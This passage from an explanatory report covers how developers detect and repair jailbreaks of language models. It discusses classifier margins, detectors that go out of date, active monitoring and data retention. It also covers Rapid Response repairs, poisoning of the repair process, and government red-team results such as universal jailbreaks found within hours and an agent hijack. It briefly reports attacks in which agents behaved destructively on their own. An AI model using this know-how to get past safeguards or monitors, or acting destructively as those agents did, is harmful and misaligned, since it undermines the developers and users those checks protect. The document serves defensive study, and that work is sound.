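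The improvement over the first generation is harder to judge because it depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic, which would make the drop about a third.

The evidence from human testing is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the new system were no better, they would have found about four on average, with a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who is testing. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

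Jailbreaks that evade classifiers may also make the model less useful to an attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly. With two jailbreaks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, it answered 49 percent and 32 percent correctly. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

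### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

No classifier can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If a developer sets the threshold exactly where it thinks harmful requests begin, some harmful requests will get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold to block some harmless requests too, so that the model answers only requests that look very clearly safe. The blocked harmless requests make up a safety margin, which minor jailbreaks get past.

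Anthropic sorts cyber uses of Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block the two riskiest: prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a company's network. Because the classifiers are set with a safety margin, they also block many low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and occasionally block benign requests.

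A security professional has the system owner's permission, but the conversation often doesn't show whether a user has it, and anyone can claim to. Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk requests until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

The margin can also give the developer an early warning. A weak jailbreak may get a request only slightly past the classifier's threshold, so someone may report it before anyone gets the harmful requests beyond the margin through.

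Automated detection affects legitimate users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5 switches to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of queries that the January system refused, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects with a wider margin.

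Forrester also expects security teams to soon share prompts that get around the blocks. If they do, a wide margin will make detection harder in one respect, because the developer will have to distinguish criminals from professionals who use the same jailbreaks for ordinary work.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

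This shows that a wide margin can be temporary, and that a developer can release a model with crude safeguards and refine them later. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give recall for the old and new classifiers. Outsiders can see how much the change helped users, but not whether it let more harmful requests through.

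### Detectors go out of date

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a detector that works well today may miss many of next year's. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly detectors become outdated, using a dataset of 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from a simulation. The researchers combined 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for the ones that worked with a wide range of harmful requests. They assumed that people would use jailbreaks that were popular or quickly gaining votes. The other 900 jailbreak prompts came mostly from online forums, and the researchers checked them by hand. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot.

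A detector trained on the first month of data and never updated missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. A developer that tested it only at launch would not have noticed the increase.

They then retrained the detector every week. Paying people to label each week's prompts would be expensive, so the detector learned from its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, its recall over the whole period was 99.7 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels also gave 99.7 percent.

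The detector could improve by training on its own labels because jailbreaks changed gradually. Each week, most new jailbreaks resembled the previous week's closely enough for the detector to recognise them, and learning from those prepared it for the following week's.

The method needs plenty of human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human-labelled data and retrained it weekly, its recall was 97.3 percent at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, compared with 99.8 percent using human labels. With monthly retraining, recall fell to 95.6 percent, about the same as with no retraining. A developer that wants to save money on labelling should therefore still pay for plenty of labels at the start.

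A detector that learns from its own labels may also never notice a jailbreak that looks completely new. For these, Piet and colleagues developed "active monitoring", which looks for a jailbreak's effect and ignores its wording:

1. An automated filter picks out prompts that got a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends each to a test model.
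4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the text a jailbreak.

The bookshop assistant in the earlier example should never give away the ending of a novel. If a prompt gets it to reveal one ending, it may simply have made a mistake. But if the same wording also gets it to reveal staff addresses and customers' orders, the wording is probably a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 95.9 percent of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The retrained detector did better on familiar jailbreaks. But on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that neither system had seen, active monitoring caught 51 percent and 79 percent of the successful ones, while the retrained detector caught 10 percent and 14 percent.

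A false positive rate of 1 percent would be far too high for automatic bans, because it could produce 100,000 false alerts in a service with 10 million conversations. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new techniques for human analysts. Once an analyst confirms one, the developer can add examples of it to the ordinary detector's training data. The method is no use against a narrow jailbreak, because a wording that works for only one request will fail with the other ten requests.

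The results probably make the problem look easier than it is now. The data are from 2023 and cover only single-message jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Real attackers can see when a classifier blocks them and change their approach.

Later work deals with part of this. Testers tried to beat the classifiers in Anthropic's 2026 system, and Cunningham and colleagues measured their probes on attacks by people whose attempts were not in the training data. However, in a month of live traffic they measured how often the system refused, not how many jailbreaks it missed, so the results can't show how fast the new detectors go out of date. Anthropic also updates classifiers after particular reports, as it did for Fable 5, but that works only for jailbreaks it has heard about.

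### Keeping conversations for 30 days

A developer can't look for patterns across conversations that it has deleted. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required these customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Forrester noted that this overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

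In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic described the policy as part of its defence against jailbreaks. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed and wanted to find and stop them quickly. It admitted that the policy hurt its relations with customers.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under this rule, which by November 2026 included Fable 5.2. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after the retention period unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

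A developer that keeps conversations for thirty days can connect hundreds of attempts made in one afternoon, but it can learn less about older misuse. Suppose criminals start using a jailbreak on March 1 and a researcher reports it on April 15. By then, Anthropic may have deleted the conversations from the first two weeks, except for any it had already flagged. It could fix the jailbreak but might never discover who used it first or what they got. An attacker could also spread a project over several months, in which case the early conversations may be deleted before the later ones happen.

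A longer retention period would help with this, but it would mean storing more confidential material, which is a target for thieves. Banks, hospitals and law firms may also be forbidden to let outsiders see certain records.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September 2026. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems still look for patterns across sessions and accounts, but alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention, though the checks on live requests still apply.

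This arrangement should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's login details or an employee is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know, but it will work badly if the people who receive the alerts are responsible for the misuse. It may also delay fixes, because when an alert reveals a new jailbreak, the bank can stop the employee who used it, but Anthropic may not learn how the jailbreak works unless the bank shares the conversation. Customers should therefore have an easy way to send a jailbreak to the developer without the confidential material around it.

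OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, says the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. It also previews Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the company keeping the customer's data.

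According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the conversations are still stored on infrastructure that the customer controls, and OpenAI is developing an option to store them on its own machines under the customer's encryption keys. This changes the meaning of "zero data retention" from nobody keeping the data to OpenAI being unable to read it. As an exception, OpenAI may keep possible images of child sexual abuse for a person to review and report.

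It is unclear how much either company will be able to learn from limited signals. A signal might show that an account is probably writing malware, which is enough to start an investigation. But an engineer would probably need the prompt to train a classifier against a new jailbreak.

### What threat reports and ban counts can show

Developers publish some of what their monitoring finds. Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) covers an October 2025 report in which OpenAI described disrupting more than 40 networks. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for activities such as creating malware or developing tools for mass surveillance. Users can stop OpenAI from training models on their conversations, but OpenAI still monitors those conversations.

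Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months. This ranged from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved agents behaving destructively on their own. Some attackers had used login details stolen from business customers, which would be hard to spot by reading one request at a time. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't say how many cases there were or how many succeeded.

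These accounts are good evidence that misuse happens and that monitoring catches some of it, but they provide much less information about jailbreaks. A fraudster who asks a model to polish a business letter may not need a jailbreak, because the request looks ordinary. To learn about jailbreaks, readers would need to know how many of the banned users had got past a safeguard and how long they had been doing so before the developer noticed.

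A count of bans does not show how much misuse the developer missed. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in one year and the developer bans 400 of them. The next year, 4,000 people misuse it and the developer bans 800. The number of bans has doubled, but the share of misusers caught has fallen from 40 to 20 percent and the number missed has risen from 600 to 3,200. The count could also double because the developer started banning people for smaller offences.

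The developer doesn't know how many harmful conversations its monitoring misses either. It could estimate the number by having people read a random sample of conversations, but misuse may be too rare for that to work. If 100 conversations in 10 million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a one in ten chance of containing even one. A more practical method is to have testers secretly misuse the model and see how many of them the monitoring catches. This measures recall, but only for the kinds of misuse the testers think to try.

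## Repairing safeguards after a jailbreak is known

A developer usually learns of a jailbreak from one prompt that worked, either reported by a researcher or caught by its own monitoring. The developer can easily block that prompt, but it is harder to block all the other prompts that could use the same trick without also refusing harmless requests that look similar.

### From the report to the release

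Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets a hosted model to write ransomware. An engineer first reproduces the result on the same model version with the same settings. Because the prompt may work only some of the time, the engineer runs it perhaps 200 times and records the success rate, which is needed later to measure how much the repair helped.

The engineer then makes variants of the jailbreak prompt. Some reword or translate it, and others use the same trick to ask for something else, such as a phishing email. The variants show how widely the jailbreak works and serve as training examples for the repair. The engineer should hold some back for testing, because a filter will nearly always catch the examples it was trained on.

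After choosing a measure, the developer tests it on the reported prompt, held-out variants of that prompt, and harmless requests. Some harmless requests should resemble forbidden ones, as when a hospital's IT manager asks how ransomware spreads. If the results are good enough, the developer can release the repair to a small share of users first, so that a mistake affects few people.

After releasing the fix, the developer can search stored conversations for earlier uses of the jailbreak and watch new ones for its return. It should also run the saved prompts again whenever it changes the model or its classifiers, because a later version may bring the weakness back.

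For a severe jailbreak, it can make sense for the developer to block the prompt crudely within hours, accept some mistaken refusals, and test a better repair while the crude one is in place.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Very fast once someone has reviewed the evidence | One user, until they open another account | A mistaken ban cuts off all of that person's work |
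| Filter a pattern | Fast | The reported prompt and others that share its wording | Usually few, unless harmless prompts contain the same pattern |
| Retrain a classifier | Slower, because it needs examples and testing | Many variants, if the examples are varied enough | More refusals of harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak |
| Retrain the model | Slowest | Possibly the underlying weakness | May change unrelated behaviour |
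| Restrict or withdraw access | Fast | Every use by the people who lose access | Legitimate users lose access too |

Developers have a practical reason to retrain a separate classifier rather than the model itself. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its own refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, and the developer can update it without changing the model.

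A developer could restrict access without shutting the model down, for example by switching off one feature, such as the ability to run code, or by answering cybersecurity requests only from customers whose identity it has checked. Withdrawing the model stops every jailbreak but also every legitimate use, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The measures also work well together. In the ransomware case, the developer could ban anyone it finds misusing the prompt and filter its wording on the first day, then deploy a retrained classifier. It should remove the filter once the classifier is in place, because old filters accumulate and each one can block harmless requests after people have forgotten why it was added.

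Researchers have also tried repairs that fall between retraining a classifier and retraining the model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a short learned prefix that is placed before everything the model reads and trained to make the model behave like a safer one. For Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the prefix increased the number of parameters by only 0.003 percent. The paper reports that the prefix reduced toxic language and bias and improved the refusal of harmful requests, with gains comparable to those of a model with stronger safety training. These are broad problems in a model's behaviour, so the results don't show how well a prefix would hold up against someone determined to make a particular jailbreak work.

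A small prefix would be easy to send to people who run open-weight models, but they would have to choose to install it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that software has app stores and automatic updates, whereas openly released models have no established way to push a patch to the copies in use. Someone who wants harmful help would have no reason to install the prefix and could delete it if it came with the model.

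### The Rapid Response experiment

Much of the current thinking about quick repairs goes back to a November 2024 experiment that Peng, Michael and colleagues reported in *Rapid Response*. People had publicly broken some of the best defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release, and a decade of work on a similar problem in image recognition had made little progress. The researchers therefore asked how much a developer could achieve by watching for new jailbreaks and learning from the first few it saw, instead of looking for a safeguard that resists every attack.

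To measure this, they built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench from six published jailbreak strategies. A defence saw a small number of successful examples of each strategy and adapted to them. The researchers then measured three things:

- how often the same strategies still worked when applied to new harmful requests
- how often altered versions of the strategies worked, which the defence had not seen
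- how often the system refused harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT

In the bookshop example, the first test would use a known trick to get the ending of a different novel. The second would change the trick itself.

Peng and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For all three, the same input classifier, Meta's Llama-Guard-2-8B, checked every prompt before it reached the model. They assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer only after the user had received it.

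One example is not enough to train a classifier, so the researchers used a method they called proliferation. They gave a successful jailbreak to another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which summarised how the jailbreak worked and then wrote a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. Many of the resulting prompts were poor. For example, one that was supposed to ask for a bomb asked instead for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency.

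Five defences used the examples and their copies in different ways:

- **Regex:** a language model wrote text patterns that matched the jailbreaks, and the system blocked any prompt that fitted one of them.
- **Guard fine-tuning:** the researchers retrained the input classifier on the jailbreaks, the copies and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Embedding:** they turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple statistical classifier on the lists.
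- **Guard few-shot:** they left the classifier as it was, but showed it the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new prompt.
- **Defence prompt:** a language model wrote a reminder of the target model's principles, which the system added to the end of the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by 99.6 percent on average, and the success rate of altered versions by 93.6 percent. If half of all attempts had worked before, 0.2 percent would still work with a known strategy and 3.2 percent with an altered one.

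The regex defence did nearly as well at first, cutting the success of known strategies more than fifteenfold after one example. But it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. This is to be expected, since an attacker can keep the idea of a jailbreak and change the text the regex matches.

Most of the benefit of guard fine-tuning came from the copies. Across the known and altered strategies together, 12 percent of attacks still succeeded without proliferation, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the copies helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the remaining successes by about 40 percent, and some upgrades let more attacks succeed. A developer with a limited budget should probably pay for more copies before a better model.

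All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning produced the smallest increase, but the test probably understated it. The researchers set the retrained classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before, and they took both their harmless training examples and their harmless test prompts from WildChat. They therefore tested the classifier on the kind of prompt it was trained on, as they partly acknowledge. The conversations had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few would resemble a nurse's questions about overdoses or a security professional's questions about malware.

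The success rates on altered strategies also warrant some caution, because the researchers chose the alterations themselves and no attacker was probing the updated classifier for gaps. The researchers warn that people who know how the repair works might design jailbreaks around it.

They also say that a quick repair suits some dangers better than others. It works well if attackers need many conversations to do serious damage, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something trivial first. In the second case, a developer that notices the model swearing on request may block the jailbreak before anyone asks about weapons. If a single answer can cause a disaster, a repair made after that answer comes too late.

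### What later studies found

Later work supports the claim that a classifier can adapt from a small amount of new material. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested a version of Llama Guard, which caught 72 percent of plainly worded harmful prompts. When they disguised the prompts in three ways, it caught between 12 and 50 percent. They then built a far smaller classifier that detects prompts unlike those it has trained on and learns from them.

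Yang and colleagues' classifier reached its best performance against a new kind of attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, though the slowest case took 38. Training on new examples often makes a model worse at what it learned earlier, so they also tested the classifier on familiar prompts. It scored 85 percent after the last update, on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the score changed by only 0.4 percent over the course of the updates. But 85 percent is modest for a service where nearly all requests are harmless. The study is stronger evidence that classifiers can adapt quickly than that this one is ready to protect millions of users.

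Piet and colleagues' work on ageing detectors is partly consistent with Peng's results. Their weekly retraining kept up with gradual change but missed most attacks of unfamiliar kinds. An altered version of a known strategy is evidently much easier to catch than a strategy nobody has seen. To save money, they also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, and recall fell from 99.8 to 97.8 percent. So a developer repairing one jailbreak should also keep ordinary and older examples in the training data.

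Attackers can also target the repair process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has adopted Rapid Response in its safeguards. They found that attackers who tamper with the jailbreaks a developer learns from can make the new classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Developers should therefore screen reports before training on them, and keep the old classifier ready in case the new one performs badly.

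In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of repairing safeguards. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models had given real help with something harmful. For each harmful prompt, they generated 19 close variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the form of the original request and five kept its harmful words. For example, if the original asked for five ways to break into a car, one harmless prompt might ask for five ways to clean a car, and another might ask how common car break-ins are.

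They used these prompts to test four repairs that push a model towards refusal by adjusting its activations while it runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, one repair, CAST, raised the refusal rate for the harmful prompts and their variants from 31 to 82 percent, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97 to 71 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, dropped by only 0.07 percentage points. A developer that checked the repair with MMLU alone would have concluded that it had almost no side effects.

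The damage varied by method and model. With the bluntest method, Google's Gemma 4B answered 28 percent of the harmless neighbours, down from 99 percent. With another method, AlphaSteer, Alibaba's small Qwen 3B model refused 93 percent of the harmful prompts and still answered 94 percent of the harmless ones. But with the same method, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 74 percent of the harmless neighbours, and most of the requests it wrongly refused had the same form as the harmful prompt but not its intent.

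Canesse and colleagues did not test retrained classifiers, so their results do not contradict Peng's. But the results do show a gap in Peng's experiment, which measured refusals on everyday conversations. A repair is most likely to go wrong on requests similar to the one it is meant to stop, and everyday conversations contain few of those.

### How fixed is fixed?

A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak could mean that the reported prompt no longer works, that similar prompts no longer work, or that the whole technique no longer works. A good test measures each of these separately.

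In the first test, the developer reruns the exact prompt, and in the second, it runs the close variants it kept out of the repair. For the third, which takes more effort, the developer can explain the technique to testers who have not seen the variants and ask them to write new prompts against the repaired system, covering several harmful subjects. PatchBench's harmful variants all make the same request as the original, so they belong to the second test. Peng's altered strategies come closer to the third, although real testers could also adjust their prompts in response to what the new safeguard blocks.

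The table gives invented results for the ransomware jailbreak, with 200 attempts behind each figure.

| | Before | After filtering a pattern | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt succeeds | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Close variants succeed | 70% | 55% | 4% |
| New prompts using the technique succeed | 60% | 58% | 25% |
| Similar harmless requests refused | 2% | 2% | 9% |

A developer that tested only the exact prompt would wrongly conclude that both repairs were complete. The filter has done almost nothing to stop the technique, whose success rate fell from 60 to 58 percent in 200 attempts, a drop that could easily be chance. Retraining the classifier has more than halved the success rate, but a quarter of new prompts still get through, and the classifier turns away more than four times as many people with legitimate questions. That might be acceptable for stopping a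 jailbreak that yields working ransomware, but not one that yields rude poems.

Even zero successes in 200 attempts doesn't prove that a prompt has stopped working. If the exact prompt still worked 1.5 percent of the time, about one in 20 such tests would record no successes. An attacker who kept trying would get through after about 67 attempts on average. Developers should publish the number of attempts along with the result, and say which of the three tests they ran. Telling customers that "the reported prompt failed 200 times, and new prompts using the same technique succeed a quarter of the time" is much more useful than telling them the jailbreak is "fixed".

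### Repairs made with government testers in 2025

The fullest public accounts of real repairs are two posts from September 12, 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and the UK's AISI. Both companies gave the government testers much more access than an ordinary attacker or bounty hunter would have.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it switched off selected safeguards and the system that bans accounts. Switching off one safeguard at a time lets testers see which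 one is failing. With account bans disabled, the testers could keep working after attempts that would otherwise have led to a ban.

AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining classifiers and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or engineered its products. In one group of cases, OpenAI had configured a product in a way that let harmful material in or out without moderation. Retraining a classifier would not have fixed this, because the material never reached the classifier.

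CAISI's best-known finding was closer to a conventional software flaw. Its team found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that seemed harmless at first because other protections kept them from being exploited. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the team could control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

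Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The testers received early versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, models with full, partial and no safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and a list of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. They could also see the classifier's scores, so they could tell whether a change to a failed prompt brought it closer to succeeding, whereas an outsider learns only that it failed.

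Anthropic's repairs ranged from narrow to very broad. It patched a weakness that let misleading text in a prompt get past the classifier, and improved its detection of disguised harmful requests. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that blocking it alone would leave others of the same kind open, so it restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness. The post does not describe the new structure. The exchange classifier that Anthropic introduced the following January, which reads the question and answer together, would be consistent with such a restructuring.

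The testers also built an automated system that improved a fairly weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal. This is a good reason not to ignore jailbreaks that still work after a repair. In the invented table, a patient attacker could start from the 4 percent of close variants that still work.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, which houses CAISI, says the work produced concrete security improvements. These accounts are credible, and the companies deserve credit for describing failures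 of their own products. But neither company published success rates from before and after its repairs, so outsiders can't tell how many of the repairs would pass the third test.

### Is patching an endless chase?

A sceptic could conclude from this that patching is futile. When developers block one jailbreak, attackers find another, and automated tools now speed up the search. Google's position is that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and nothing in the research suggests that attackers will stop searching.

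Repairs can still make jailbreaks harder to carry out. Suppose each attempt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The attacker will succeed before being banned about 96 percent of the time. If a repair cuts the chance of success to 0.5 percent per attempt, that figure falls to 20 percent, and the attacker will need about five accounts on average. This effect requires both the repair and the bans. AISI saw the same pattern with OpenAI's safeguards, where jailbreaks still existed but were hard to develop without attracting attention.

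Some repairs hinder attackers far more than others do. If a repair filters a specific pattern, an attacker can get around it by rewording the prompt, which may take a few minutes. If the repair stops most uses of the technique, the attacker has to find a new one, and fewer people can do that.

The argument is weaker if attackers can practise somewhere else. They might develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them, and try it on the hosted model only once it works. One skilled person can also develop a jailbreak and post it for everyone. A developer that wants to keep jailbreaking difficult therefore has to notice public jailbreaks quickly and can't rely on bans alone.

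Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested 82 models from 24 providers to see whether a defence tuned for one would protect another. Each defence was text added to the model's input. Defences transferred best between models that answered questions in similar ways, and this similarity predicted transfer better than whether the same company had made both models. Defences tuned on three well-chosen models gave most of the benefit of tuning one for every model. A retrained classifier might not transfer in the same way as these simple defences, but a developer warned about a rival's jailbreak may not have to start its repair from scratch.

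Making jailbreaks harder works well against fraudsters, who can turn to easier targets, but much less well against a well-funded group that needs only one answer. When a developer finds a working jailbreak for one of the few subjects where a single answer could be catastrophic, it should restrict access to that subject first and restore it once the repair has passed all three tests.

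## Measuring how hard a jailbreak is to find

After a good repair, an attacker has to find a new jailbreak. The longer that takes, the more protection the repair gives, but the most common measure of safeguards doesn't show how long the search takes.

### What a success rate leaves out

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get a harmful answer. A tester usually takes a fixed list of harmful requests, combines them with known jailbreaks and counts the successes. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so it works well for checking whether a new classifier is better than the old one. But it leaves out the attacks a determined attacker would try beyond those on the list.

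Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. But Anthropic also disclosed that AISI, whose experts develop their own attacks, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. The partner's result is encouraging about Fable 5's resistance to people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it is very little evidence of how the model would fare against people who invent them.

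The result also depends heavily on the method of attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested several automated attacks on Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised each request in a fixed way succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. The strongest attack, which adapted to the model's replies, succeeded on 8.5 percent of the requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent with Fable 5. No human expert took part, so these figures don't show the limit of what an attacker could do either.

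A jailbreak's success rate also depends on the counting method and the judges. Franco used six disguises and counted each as a separate attempt, so the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 are 0.17 percent of 46,956 attempts. If each success involved a different request, the disguises worked on 1 percent of the requests. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The strictest judge alone would have counted 20 percent of the answers the panel reviewed as harmful, and the most lenient 66.5 percent. A reader who sees a 5 percent success rate in one study and 10 percent in another can't tell which model is safer without checking how each study counted attempts and judged answers.

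### Counting expert hours

The alternative is to measure the effort an attacker spends before finding a working jailbreak, in expert hours, attempts or money. AISI has published the best-known figures in hours. Its red-teamers, experts who attack a system to test it, try to find a universal jailbreak and record how long it takes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. On the second, experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

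UKTN (2025) described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. That is a fair comparison of the two systems, but AISI did not name them, so they may come from different developers. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other systems released at about the same time. The ten minutes also excludes the time spent finding the weakness, which somebody else had already discovered and published.

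The strength of safeguards also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies (2025), compared five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build extra monitoring for one subject and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. A single figure for a whole model would therefore not show where its safeguards are weakest.

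AISI found little sign that more capable models resist jailbreaks better. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The effort a developer put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

### The tests of 2026

AISI went on to test safeguards against cyberattacks in three major models. The table sets these tests beside the earlier pair.

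| System | Subject | What "universal" meant | Testers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unnamed systems, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | Works across a range of malicious requests | Programming interface, sometimes before release or with different safeguards | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | Worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied | A version representative of the launch model, and one that refused less | Found after 6 hours |
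| Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards | Access before launch, for a brief initial period | Progress towards one |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels | Found in every round, often within hours |

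The third and fourth columns matter when comparing the times. The six hours for GPT-5.5 look slightly worse than the seven hours in the earlier test, but the two tests differed in subject and access. A jailbreak that works on every query in a supplied set may fail on queries outside it.

OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The company then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration error. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and AISI published no comparable figure for the ones users got.

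AISI's testers could see much more of GPT-5.6's defences than a criminal could, including the monitor's reasoning after each failure. This helped them work out what to change next, while an outsider would have to guess, so a real attacker would probably have needed longer than AISI did. The result is still not reassuring, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability and worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

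### Was there a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

On June 12, 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. By then the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours testing the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

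This is consistent with AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, because that progress was partial. Anthropic's definition is also demanding. It excludes a method that unlocks many cyber requests but needs fresh work for each new situation. Such a method might still pass the first stage of review used for the private firms that tested GPT-5.6, where a jailbreak could pass if it produced forbidden answers to multiple examples.

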